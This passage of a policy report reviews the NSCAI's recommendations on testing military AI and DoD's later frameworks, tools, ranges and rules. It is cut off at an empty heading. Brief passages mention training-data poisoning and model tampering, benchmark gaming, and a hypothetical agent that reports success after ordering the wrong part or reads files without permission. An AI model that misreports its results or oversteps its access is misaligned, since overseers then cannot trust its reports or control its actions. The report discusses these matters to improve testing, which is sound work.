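# The National Security Commission on AI's recommendations on testing AI systems, and what came of them

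## Who was the commission, and why did it say AI needs a new kind of testing?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an advisory body that the US Congress created in 2018 to recommend how the country should develop and use AI for national security. It began work in the spring of 2019 and delivered its final report in March 2021. It addressed testing in every set of recommendations it published in 2020 and 2021. The commission said the Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) could not tell whether an AI system would work as intended using its usual methods. It asked DoD to develop new methods and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency for measurement and standards, to supply metrics.

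Congress created the commission through section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Congress and the executive branch nominated its fifteen commissioners, according to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The other members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, laboratory scientists, and former officials such as Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, according to *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), an announcement carried by Datanami.

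The commission could only advise. It drafted legislative text and executive orders for others to adopt, and Congress put some of its proposals into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out. But the commission had no budget for test equipment and no authority over anyone who tests weapons. It depended on the Secretary of Defense, NIST or Congress to carry out its recommendations on testing.

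### How the military tests a system

Testing and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out whether a system meets its specification (verification) and does the job its users need (validation). A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a radio may transmit at exactly the power its specification requires and still be useless to soldiers in a forest.

DoD has traditionally tested systems in two stages. Developmental testing, done during design and engineering, checks whether the system meets its technical specification. Operational testing comes afterwards, with typical users in realistic conditions, and checks whether the system can carry out its mission. *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities* (National Academies, 2021) describes operational testing as fundamental because a weapon has to perform against determined adversaries as well as meet its stated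 requirements. After operational testing, DoD fields the system by delivering it to the forces that will use it.

This order makes sense for a tank, whose design is settled before testing and then stays more or less the same for decades. It makes less sense for software, and people had complained about that long before the commission existed. Software engineers call a one-way process of design, construction and testing "waterfall". The National Research Council, in *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010), traced the model to work by Winston Royce in 1970 and found it still at least implicit in the way DoD oversaw its information technology programmes. The Defense Innovation Board (2018), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, listed dos and don'ts for military software. One of the don'ts was requiring operational testing after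 development and before approval to deploy. The board wanted automated test environments instead, so that testing could start earlier and run continuously.

### Why the commission thought AI breaks the sequence

The commissioners made the same complaint and added reasons specific to AI, most of which they set out in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* in July 2020.

The commissioners began with unfamiliar settings. Any test covers a limited range of conditions. With conventional software, an engineer can often work out how the program will behave in other conditions, because somebody wrote its rules. A machine-learning model gets its rules from data, and the commissioners wrote that it is difficult to assure its behaviour in uses and environments that nobody anticipated. The testing chapter of NSCAI's final report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, describes AI systems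 as brittle at the edges of their competence and those edges as hard to anticipate. In a note, the commissioners acknowledged that people and ordinary software have limits too, but said there is less science on why, when and how AI fails. A good test score therefore applies to a range of conditions that the tester cannot fully define. In the July memo, the commissioners concluded that DoD should validate an AI system for each particular use, and evaluate and certify it again at regular intervals.

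Even a system used only in its intended setting can go wrong because of drift, a change over time in the data it receives. Suppose a model identifies military vehicles in overhead images, and then the enemy repaints its trucks or the images start coming from a new camera with a different colour balance. The software hasn't changed since it passed its test, but the test result no longer describes its performance. If testing ends when the system is fielded, nobody will be checking for this.

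The usual cure for drift is to retrain the model on newer data, but then the version in use is no longer the one that passed testing. NSCAI expected machine-learning systems to go through rapid updates, with tests and quality checks on each one in a controlled environment before release. Its example was Tesla, which collects data from its customers' cars, uses them to improve its models centrally, and tests each update before sending it to the whole fleet. The commissioners did not expect DoD to let individual systems learn by themselves in the field when safety was at stake. The worry was therefore about frequent releases, because by the time an operational test that takes a year to plan and run is finished, engineers will have replaced the tested model several times.

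Adversaries can also attack the model itself. NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a companion paper from the same month, lists three ways to do this: contaminating the training data, querying a model to recover its secret features, and tampering with a model while a developer downloads it. Operational testers have always assumed an enemy who jams or shoots at a finished weapon, but someone who poisons training data does the damage before the first developmental test begins.

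In its chapter on testing and confidence, NSCAI noted that people trust machines too much in some contexts and too little in others, and that measuring the performance of a human-AI team is an unsolved problem. A detector that does extremely well in the laboratory is useless if its operators ignore the alarms, and does harm if they accept them without checking. The *Key Considerations* also described integrated exercises in which failures came from the interaction of several systems, though no single component had an error.

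Some of these reasons make a stronger case than others for treating AI separately. Nearly all modern software is updated frequently, and the Defense Innovation Board had already based an argument on those updates that did not depend on AI. Operational tests already have typical users operate the systems. Machine-learning systems are distinctive because they are unpredictable outside tested conditions, sensitive to drift and open to attack through their training process. The commission wrote in its final report that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed", but it had said in the *Key Considerations* that existing methods, such as detailed performance records and ways of detecting shifts in the data, already allow continuous monitoring. Much of what it wanted was familiar testing, done earlier and more often and continued after fielding, along with research where no good method existed.

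Official opinion has since moved closer to the commission's view that testing should be continuous. The Defense Science Board (2024), another advisory panel, called for the Department of Defense (DoD) to go beyond testing tied to acquisition and move to continuous testing that flows into training and operations. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, gives almost the same reason as the commission did, which is that developers keep refining machine-learning models, so evaluation has to begin with development and keep going. DoD's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), now defines developmental testing as a continuum that includes testing during operations and sustainment. This doesn't prove that the commission caused the change, because many people had asked for something similar before 2020. Procedures are also harder to change than definitions,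 and in December 2025 the congressional watchdog, GAO, was still telling DoD in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) to update its policies to support the modernization of testing.

### Justified confidence, and how much of it is enough

The commission said testing should produce "justified confidence," meaning that people's reliance on a system rests on evidence about how it performs. It took the term from an international standard on software assurance, which defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence and adds that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds they need. The term came into wider use, including at the National Academies. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) reports on a workshop that their board on Army research held in September 2022, and their *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, on AI in the Department of the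 Air Force, treats justified confidence as a core concept.

The commission wanted the military to adopt AI faster, and it saw weak testing as one of the obstacles. If systems routinely failed to work as designed, the commissioners wrote, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them. In the July memo, they had argued that good testing would let DoD pursue AI more aggressively.

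The commission said officials would have to answer the question, "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" It did not ask for certainty. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), released that January, has the fullest discussion. It says that in combat it may sometimes be reasonable to use a system that offers an immediate military advantage while recognizing that it might fail. In other cases, a reasonable commander might want the highest assurance of reliability before fielding a system when lives are at risk.

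This rule leaves many decisions open, since lives are at risk in combat too. A unit under missile attack might accept an unproven interceptor because it would otherwise be hit, but it might refuse an unproven target-recognition system whose errors could kill civilians or friendly troops. The choice depends on how the harm from a failure compares with the harm from going without the system, and the commission left that judgment to the people in charge. The tester's job is to tell them how likely the system is to fail, and under what conditions. The commissioners complained that testers could not yet do this for AI, because agencies had no common metrics for whether a system would perform as intended.

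### From the first memo to the final report

The commission published its advice in instalments, and its requests on testing changed along the way. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) treated testing as a research problem. It urged Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research to $2 billion for fiscal year 2021, and named TEVV as one of six priority areas for both civilian and defence money. The stated aim was to better understand how to conduct TEVV for AI, which suggests that nobody knew how to do it well.

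In its second-quarter memo that July, the commission recommended a common testing framework for DoD, shared tools for setting up test beds, and outside test beds for commercial products. It said one reason such resources were scarce was that the armed services' laboratories are funded project by project, which leaves them without steady money to maintain test equipment.

The *Key Considerations* paper came out with that memo and had a wider audience: DoD, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services. NSCAI wanted them to apply its practices to the systems they buy as well as those they build. Before fielding, an agency should

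- test with data that represent the setting in which it will use the system, and look deliberately for blind spots and unfairness;
- compare the system with the best current performance, which may be that of a human operator, and measure the human and the machine together;
- establish how the system performs in abnormal as well as normal conditions, and stress the points at which it connects to other systems;
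- set a team to attack it, a practice known as red teaming.

After an agency fields a system, it should maintain the data sets as well as the software, monitor continuously whether the system stays within acceptable limits, and test the system again when it moves to a new place or takes on a new class of task. The agency should also watch for unplanned behaviour when people combine systems in ways the developers did not foresee. The developer's documentation should state in advance what re-testing the system will need.

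The paper is a sensible checklist with few numbers. An agency could follow every item and still not know what error rate should stop a deployment. The commissioners acknowledged that much work remained on choosing metrics.

The subcommittees on responsible AI and on test and evaluation at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), DoD's central AI office from 2018 until 2022, both compared the department's practices with the paper's recommendations. NSCAI reported this in a footnote to the January draft, as a sign that departments were already integrating its advice. The footnote supports a weaker claim, because the commission described the purpose of the exercise as determining which *existing* practices corresponded to the recommendations. That is a useful inventory, but a match would show that DoD was already following the practice before the commission recommended it.

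NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) added little on how DoD should test. It proposed national test beds for university and industry researchers working on applications in the public interest. It also listed test beds and test ranges among the parts of a digital ecosystem for national security research, but left the ecosystem's details to the final report. An annex aligned the *Key Considerations* with principles of AI ethics.

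The commission softened its central request to DoD between the draft of January 2021 and the final report of March. In the draft, it wanted the department to "adopt a sweeping package of testing and evaluation processes, methods, and resources". In the final report, it said DoD should "tailor and develop" its TEVV policies and capabilities as AI systems grow in number, scope and complexity. Tailoring a policy means keeping it and adjusting it, which a department could more easily claim to have done than adopting a sweeping package. The final report kept the draft's diagnosis, including the line about an entirely new type of TEVV, and included an abridged version of the *Key Considerations* in its *Appendices and Blueprints*.

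The list of measures under the request grew between the two versions. Both called for a framework and culture of continuous testing, for testing tools that are easier to obtain across DoD, and for new or updated test ranges. In March the commissioners also called for restructuring the processes behind requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. The July memo had already included a way of writing testable requirements as the first item in its proposed framework. Making this a separate measure matters because testers measure a system against its requirements. If a model is required to "reliably" identify vehicles, with no error rate or the conditions in which it applies, no test can settle whether the model passes. Testers can't fix this on their own because other officials write the requirements, often years before there is anything to test.

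## What testing framework and tools did it ask for, and what did the Pentagon build?

NSCAI made its detailed testing requests to DoD in the July 2020 memo. It asked for a framework, meaning a common way of deciding what to test in an AI system and how, and for shared testing tools. DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over from the JAIC in 2022, has since published four testing frameworks and commissioned a set of software tools called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). The frameworks follow the commission's outline closely but leave out much of the detail it wanted, and the software covers only a small part of the commission's list of tools.

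### What the commission asked for

In Recommendation 5 of the memo, NSCAI said that an AI testing framework should:

1. establish a process for writing requirements that testers can check and that describe realistic performance in operation;
2. provide methods and metrics for checking those requirements, including ethical principles, robustness and resistance to attack;
3. define when a system needs evaluating again because its use, its surroundings or its data have changed;
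4. encourage testers to build the users' actual workflow into the test;
5. issue data quality standards for choosing training and test sets;
6. support modular designs with standard connection points, to which testers can attach automated test software;
7. follow a repeating cycle that starts with the AI component and works outward to the whole system, the human interface and operations, including work with people and other AI systems;
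8. stay flexible enough for different missions whose requirements change.

The memo's example was object detection in overhead imagery. If every team with such a detector ran the same core tests, DoD could compare the products, decide where to use each one, and know which to switch to if an adversary compromised the model in use.

The commissioners wanted the Secretary of Defense to appoint and fund a lead entity, which would write the framework with DoD's existing AI testers within six months of receiving the task. They thought the entity could draw on a National AI Engineering Initiative that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had just launched with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland. The six-month deadline was optimistic because, as the commissioners wrote in the same memo, many of the test methods AI needs still required significant research.

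In Recommendation 6, the commissioners asked for a roadmap for testing tools but set no deadline. They wanted modelling and simulation services, virtual environments that testers could blend with live equipment, and digital twins, which are software replicas of particular physical systems. Simulation lets testers try a system in realistic conditions early, when faults are cheaper to fix. The commissioners also wanted instrumentation to show what is happening inside an AI module, integration testing, synthetic (computer-generated) data, capture of data for further development, and a software environment that joins development, security and operations. They wanted cut-down versions of the performance checks for use in the field.

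The JAIC had already begun some of this work by building test tools for the Joint Common Foundation, its shared platform for developing AI, and the commissioners presented their recommendation partly as a way to support that effort. The continuous testing and monitoring that the final report called for requires data capture, because nobody can measure drift without records from fielded systems.

### The four frameworks, and a truck detector to try them on

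The CDAO was planning frameworks within months of its creation. In the briefing *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (August 2022), CDAO officials said the frameworks would help testers without AI expertise build "justified confidence" in DoD systems, as the commission had wanted. Their list, which was longer than what was eventually released, included responsible AI, trustworthy autonomy and assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for use.

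On 20 May 2024, nearly four years after the memo, the office announced four frameworks, for the AI model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). This was much slower than the commissioners had intended, though it did not strictly miss their six-month deadline, which was to run from a formal tasking.

A detector for military trucks in aerial images can illustrate what a tester does under each framework. The numbers below are invented.

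Model testing examines the AI model, its data and its algorithms in isolation. The tester checks the integrity of the data, looks for bias, and measures how the model copes with difficult or changed inputs. For the truck detector, this means confirming that people labelled the test images correctly and that none of the images were in the training set, then counting hits and false alarms. If the developer tested the detector in a desert and the military wants to use it over a forest, the tester also needs to measure how well it works on forest images.

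| Invented figures | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trucks in the open | 900 | 40 |
| Trucks under trees | 100 | 60 |
| Trucks found (95% of those in the open, 50% of those under trees) | 905 | 68 |
| Share of all trucks found | 90.5% | 68% |
| False alarms (one per 100 images) | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real trucks | 90% | 40% |

The detector spots trucks in the open equally well in both places, and the same is true of trucks under trees. It finds a smaller share of the trucks in the forest because a larger share of them are under trees. Its alarms are also much less likely to be correct there, because trucks are rarer but false alarms are just as common.

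A tester who had recorded the two kinds of truck separately in the desert could have predicted the forest score, since 40% of 95 plus 60% of 50 is 68. But testing in the forest would still be necessary. The 50% figure comes from only 100 desert trucks under trees, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the prediction assumes that a few desert trees hide a truck as well as a forest canopy does.

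Systems integration testing checks how the model works with the equipment around it. The CDAO lists functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security as things to check. Suppose the aircraft compresses its images to send them over a radio link, and the loss of detail causes the detector to find 60 of the 100 forest trucks instead of 68. The model's developer would not have seen this drop, because the test images were uncompressed.

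In human-systems integration testing, testers study whether users trust the system too much or too little, how heavy their mental workload is, and whether they understand what the system shows them. CDAO's February 2024 briefing, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, describes the aim as finding out whether the system helps people observe their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Here the analysts receive 160 alarms, 100 of them false. Suppose they confirm 54 of the 60 real trucks and wrongly confirm 20 of the false alarms. The tester would also want to know whether they do as well at the end of a night shift, after hours of mostly false alarms.

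Operational testing uses representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries to assess whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. Suppose the opposing force keeps moving its trucks, so that 18 of the 54 correct reports arrive too late to be useful. The system has then correctly reported 36 of the 100 trucks in time. The desert score of 90.5% alone would have badly misled a commander, although 36 could still be a good result if analysts working without the detector find 20.

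### What the frameworks leave out

The four frameworks cover AI components, system integration, human-machine interfaces and operations, which matches the commission's seventh point almost word for word. The match doesn't show that the CDAO took its design from the memo, because human-systems and operational testing are long-established fields and the JAIC was already organizing its AI testing along similar lines. Pinelis (2021), in a JAIC briefing that October, described a purchase agreement, open to all DoD components, that covered AI test tools, human-systems testing and operational testing.

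The Pentagon's work matches the commission's recommendations less closely on metrics and data standards. The CDAO called its frameworks a first step and promised guidebooks and codebooks with more technical depth. Its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a guide for project teams, leaves performance measures and thresholds to each project and says future versions will include benchmarks and test metrics for common models and uses. A team with a truck detector can therefore learn that it should test in the forest, but not whether 68% is good enough.

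Some of that restraint is sensible, because an acceptable miss rate depends on the mission. But some scoring rules don't. For example, an image detector draws a box around each truck, and testers need a rule for how closely the box must fit before the truck counts as found. If two vendors use different rules, nobody can compare their scores, and comparison was one of the commission's main reasons for wanting a common framework.

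The CDAO's summaries of the four frameworks also don't cover how to write testable requirements, which came first on the commission's list. The model framework includes monitoring for drift, but the summaries don't specify how large a change must be to require retesting. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a web page for teams preparing to adopt AI, names continuous monitoring as the goal and prompts teams to check whether they have the tools and processes for it. Monitoring is difficult in practice because once the truck detector is in use, nobody knows how many trucks it has missed. The people monitoring it have to watch for indirect signs, such as a rise in the share of alarms that analysts reject.

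The commission had wanted one joint framework, but testers now have to reconcile guidance from two offices. One of these, the research and engineering office, produced the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which it describes as consensus-based guidance.

The commissioners anticipated a more basic objection, that no framework can fit all military AI. A truck detector, a program that predicts engine failures and a swarm of drones fail in different ways, and a procedure general enough for all of them may not be much use to any of their testers. The commissioners wrote that the framework would not be "one size fits all" and would instead offer core capabilities and guidance that testers could adapt. They also limited the common suite of tests to similar types of system, so they did not expect anyone to compare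 a detector's score with a drone swarm's.

This is a reasonable answer, but it requires someone to write a detailed suite for each family of systems. General frameworks can't replace those suites. A tester without AI expertise can learn from a framework which questions to ask, but must still find an expert to choose the metrics and interpret the answers. DoD has filled in the most detail for image recognition, through JATIC.

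### JATIC

Before JATIC, the JAIC had set up the purchase agreement that Pinelis described. CrowdAI (2022), one of the companies selected, reported that the agreement had a ceiling of $249 million. That is the most DoD could order, and does not show how much DoD spent.

On 21 November 2022, the CDAO's test directorate issued a call to industry for JATIC prototypes. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*, the directorate wanted a suite of interoperable tools for testing AI models, with prototypes in fiscal year 2023 and the successful ones developed further into production software. The call covered computer vision models that classify images and those that detect objects in them. Bennet (2022), in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, listed language processing, systems integration, human-machine evaluation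 and performance monitoring as out-of-scope issues that the programme hoped to address.

Contractors do much of the building. One of them is the software company Kitware, whose *CDAO JATIC* says the reason for the programme is that DoD programmes had each been developing their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools were mature or would work together. The commission had made a similar complaint. Kitware says the software gives insight into a model's performance, effectiveness, robustness and safety. For a detector, performance means counts like those in the table above. To measure robustness, a tester can add haze or blur to the same images in steps and see how quickly the detector starts to miss trucks. A detector that drops from 90% to 85% in light haze is a safer choice than one that drops from 93% to 60%, even though the second scores better on clear images.

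The CDAO also lists reproducibility and traceability among JATIC's purposes. These matter when developers update a model often. If testers can rerun the same test on each version and trace every result to a particular model and data set, they can tell whether an update made the detector better or worse.

There is little public evidence that anyone relies on JATIC for real decisions. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2024), a CDAO video from July of that year, demonstrates the tools by following an imaginary test engineer who uses JATIC dashboards to test image models from vendors and the government. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, advertised a project to try out the tools and judge their usability, relevance and consistency, a step that comes before wide adoption. *Integrating AI into Government Agencies*, by MetroStar, another contractor, calls the programme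 a vital platform for testing AI across DoD, but a company can be expected to praise its own project.

The best evidence that the CDAO has tested more than demonstration models is a conference presentation by its officials Elliot and Mehmood, *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*. It offered lessons from testing critical AI systems, including how to measure data drift, test AI connected to older systems, and test continuously. The public record does not show whether a JATIC result has ever led anyone to field a system or refuse to.

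JATIC partly matches Recommendation 6. It supplies shared tools for examining a model closely, and its interoperable design fits the commission's wish for joint capabilities that testers can reuse. But the commission also asked for integration testing and for data capture after fielding, and the 2022 call left out both systems integration and performance monitoring. Simulation, digital twins and blended live and virtual environments are a different kind of tool from JATIC's. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed the creation of virtual environments and simulations among the shortcomings in the Department of the Air Force.

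For the truck detector, JATIC would help a tester discover the fall from 90.5% to 68%. It was not designed to find the eight trucks lost to image compression, the ones analysts dismissed, or the ones that had driven away.

### Language models and agents

The commissioners had assumed that DoD would start with narrow AI for defined uses, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not narrow. An officer can use the same model to summarize intelligence reports, draft a supply order and write computer code, so no single set of test questions represents its use. Scoring is also harder, because the question of whether a picture contains a truck has one right answer, while two quite different summaries of a report can both be good.

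The CDAO hired Scale AI to work on this in 2024. Scale agreed to create a test and evaluation framework for language models, with benchmarks based on DoD's own uses, according to Jotup's *Scale AI Partners with DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, a copy of Scale's announcement. The metrics were meant to identify models that give accurate and relevant answers using DoD's terminology and knowledge bases. Scale planned to run the benchmarks on its own platform.

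The commission had also recommended outside test beds for commercial AI. It preferred that these draw on government-sponsored research centres, which it described as free from profit motive and conflict of interest, but it allowed for other contractors. Scale described itself in the announcement as a testing partner to the leading AI companies, so it works for some of the developers whose products DoD needs to compare. That is a good reason for DoD to own the test questions and be able to run them without Scale, even if Scale's benchmarks are sound.

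DoD also ran a crowdsourced red-teaming programme in which people looked by hand for failures in language models for use in military medicine. Healthcare IT News reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that participants found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. This is a count of possible problems, and a failure rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many attempts the participants made. The findings are more useful for building test sets, which DoD planned to do.

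CDAO released *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) for project leaders that December. The toolkit turns DoD's earlier guidance on generative AI's risks into assessments that teams can work through from design to use.

In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (a DoD office that buys commercial technology) and ODNI made the request closest to what the commission had wanted. They asked companies for government-specific benchmarks and an "evaluation harness", software that runs any AI system through the same tests and scores it. The programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT, and responses were due by 24 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*. The agencies wanted the harness to work with any vendor's product, run on classified and unclassified networks, and serve many programmes.

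Several of the requirements resemble those in the 2020 memo. The harness should automatically evaluate each new model and continue to monitor it, simulate poor or broken communications, and launch attacks on a model without a human having to write each one. It should also let experts compare how people alone, AI alone and the two together perform the same task. The agencies also asked for benchmarks that resist gaming, a problem the commission's list did not mention. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them, which makes its score a poor measure of how it will handle new ones. No award appears to have been announced, so it is unclear whether the agencies got the harness.

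DoD has started using language models without waiting for a shared set of tests. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on DoD's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Eleven days later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked effort to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work. The commissioners had imagined an enemy forcing such a switch by compromising a model, but whatever the cause, officials need to know whether the replacement does each job as well as the old model did. They could find out quickly from a shared set of tests already run on both.

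Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf, are even harder to test. Suppose an agent has to reorder spare parts. The tester can't judge it by its final message alone, because it may report success after ordering the wrong part, or order the right part after opening files it had no permission to read. The tester needs a simulated supply system where the agent can act without doing harm, a record of every step, and a list of steps that count as failure even when the order is correct. The commission's requests for simulation, instrumentation and tests of several AI systems working together would all help. But none of the CDAO's four frameworks is specifically about agents. The 2026 request covers any AI system, though the requirements DefenseScoop reported do not include a separate method for testing agents.

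## What became of the test ranges, the testing rules and the testing staff?

DoD has opened a proving ground where companies can fly AI software on military drones, and issued binding rules for testing autonomous weapons and other systems that use AI. It was already planning a combined live and simulated range for AI when the commission wrote its July 2020 memo, but in early 2026 DoD's operational testers were still asking for a credible simulated range for autonomous systems. In 2025 DoD cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half.

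### Test beds for commercial AI

In Recommendation 7 of the memo, NSCAI asked DoD to pay for test beds at federally funded research centres, university research centres or other contractors. Staff at the test beds would pick military jobs that need AI, try commercial and academic products on them, and list the needs that no company was meeting. DoD could use that list to decide which technology to buy and which to develop itself.

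The commissioners set no deadline or budget. They acknowledged that the idea came partly from the Defense Business Board, a panel of outside advisers, which had recommended in 2016 that research centres vet commercial technology for DoD. The commissioners didn't want the test beds to duplicate the work of offices that already looked for commercial products, such as AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm.

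AFWERX became a sponsor of the closest equivalent to such a test bed, the Autonomy, Data and AI Experimentation proving ground in Florida. Eglin Air Force Base's *Eglin steps up as proving ground for digital modernization effort* describes it as a venture of AFWERX and the CDAO, led by the base's 96th Test Wing. A military unit therefore runs the tests, although the commission had preferred research centres. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the proving ground has taken a contractor's test plan to execution in as little as six weeks, though a typical company may wait longer.

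The proving ground was still active in August 2025, when testers flew the Osprey MK III, a seven-foot, 50-pound drone, with another company's navigation software. King (2025), in *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*, reported that this aircraft had never carried an outside developer's software before. The software estimates the drone's position without GPS, which an enemy can jam or fake. Small companies do not have to pay for tests, and they get an official Air Force report.

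An AFWERX officer told King that this was a "black-box" test, meaning testers measure how well the software navigates without examining how it works. They can compare products this way even if companies keep their code secret. But if a drone gets lost over water, a black-box test may not reveal why. The commission had also asked for instruments that show what is happening inside an AI system.

The JAIC's 2021 purchase agreement gave DoD another, easier way to hire outside testers, but each programme still had to decide to order a test and find the money for it. The commission had criticized similar project-by-project funding at DoD's laboratories.

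More recently, DoD has tried out commercial products through contests. On its web page *Accelerating Capability Delivery to the Warfighter Through Experimentation and Test*, the Test Resource Management Center (TRMC), which funds DoD's test ranges and test technology, advertises $1.1 billion in prototype orders for the winners of a "gauntlet" for low-cost attack drones. A contest can show which drone performed best that day, but it takes many flights to learn how often a drone fails. If a drone's software fails on 5% of flights, a tester has only a 40% chance of seeing a failure in ten flights and would need 59 flights to raise that chance to 95%.

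### The range for AI and autonomy

Testers can use simulation to run more trials than a range has time or space for. A live, virtual and constructive (LVC) range combines real equipment, people in simulators and forces that exist only in software. For example, a tester could fly five real drones that cooperate with 95 simulated ones, without needing airspace and radio frequencies for all 100.

The commission's final report called for new or updated LVC ranges for AI, but DoD had already started on one. A note in the July 2020 memo says that the commission's proposed test tools would support TRMC's efforts to build "a new LVC Autonomy and AI test range". The commission can therefore be credited with supporting the range, but not with proposing it first.

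TRMC's spending on AI testing rose afterwards, mostly because Congress added money. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) shows $21 million for autonomy and AI test technology in fiscal year 2022 and $99 million in 2023. Congress added $76 million of the 2023 money to start work on "AI hubs" and simulations of autonomous systems across land, sea and air. DoD requested $47 million for 2024, more than twice the 2022 figure, and projected between $41 million and $48 million a year through 2028.

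In the same budget document, DoD describes Assured DevSecOps of Autonomous Systems (ADAS) as a leading effort to address gaps that the commission identified. The project covers testing from the first analysis of a mission through to operations. It was under way by 2021, when the National Academies urged DoD to keep supporting it and to develop common standards, measurements and scenarios for testing AI. DoD may have shaped ADAS around the commission's advice, or described existing work in terms that Congress would recognize.

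Some of the technology in the budget document would help with problems the commission raised. One tool searches for the conditions in which an autonomous system switches from succeeding to failing, so that testers can use their few live flights to test those conditions. Suppose a drone avoids collisions easily at low speeds and never at very high ones. Testers would learn little from flights at either extreme, but a simulation can find the speed at which the drone starts to fail, and testers can check that result in the air. Another tool makes a copy of a system's behaviour that runs faster than real time, and testers can run many copies at once.

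TRMC also developed a tool that warns testers when a system that learns in the field has learned so much that its earlier validation no longer applies. The tool can also help them judge whether a system trained in cities is fit for the desert. The commission had asked for rules on when a system needs retesting, and this tool could provide evidence for applying such rules. However, officials write budget documents to justify funding, and the one describing these tools does not show how often testers used them.

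The combined range was still a goal in 2025. George Rumford, TRMC's director, told a House subcommittee that the centre wanted to integrate live, virtual and constructive testing so that it could assess drone swarms almost continuously (Rumford, 2025, *Statement of Mr. George J. Rumford*). TRMC was working with the Defense Innovation Unit and the military's Indo-Pacific command to expand DoD's capacity to test autonomous systems. It was also sending out mobile test equipment, partly to help companies with no experience of getting onto a military base for a test.

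Later assessments found gaps in simulation like the one the National Academies reported in the Air Force in 2023. *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called for common, validated simulation tools so that programmes would stop building their own. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) said in its annual report, published in March 2026, that DoD should invest in a "credible synthetic range capability" for autonomous systems.

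The wording of DOT&E's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* suggests that DoD had some testing resources but that they were inadequate. DOT&E wanted a range where testers could connect a system's real computer or software to a simulated battlefield. It also wanted safe spaces with radio frequencies and recording equipment for operating several unmanned systems at once. Testers still need live ranges even with more simulation, because they have to check that a simulated drone behaves like a real one before they can trust the simulation's results.

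### Rules that bind and guidance that doesn't

DoD Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets binding rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by its operator. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. If developers change a system after its first operational test, they must test it again to confirm that the change has not weakened its critical safety features.

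This is close to what the commission wanted for updated models, but DoD did not get it from the commission, since the 2012 version of the directive already required retesting after changes. The directive covers only weapons, so it would probably not apply to the truck detector in the earlier example, which alerts analysts while other people decide whether to attack.

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, sets binding procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing measures how well equipment survives attack and how much damage a weapon does. The research and engineering office's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, are only advice, as are the CDAO's frameworks.

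Testers can't apply even a binding rule if they don't know that a system contains AI. CNAS warned about "hidden AI" and recommended that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing problems. In a later GAO survey, an Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

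CNAS also thought some safety rules for tests were too strict for the new systems. A crash during a test can destroy an expensive drone, but it doesn't pose the same risk to human life as the crash of a crewed aircraft. CNAS recommended that DoD account for this in its test safety policies to make testing more efficient. This would allow more trials without lowering the standard a system has to meet.

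The rules may change again. A House Armed Services subcommittee's draft for the fiscal year 2027 defence act lists sections on a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

### Requirements reform

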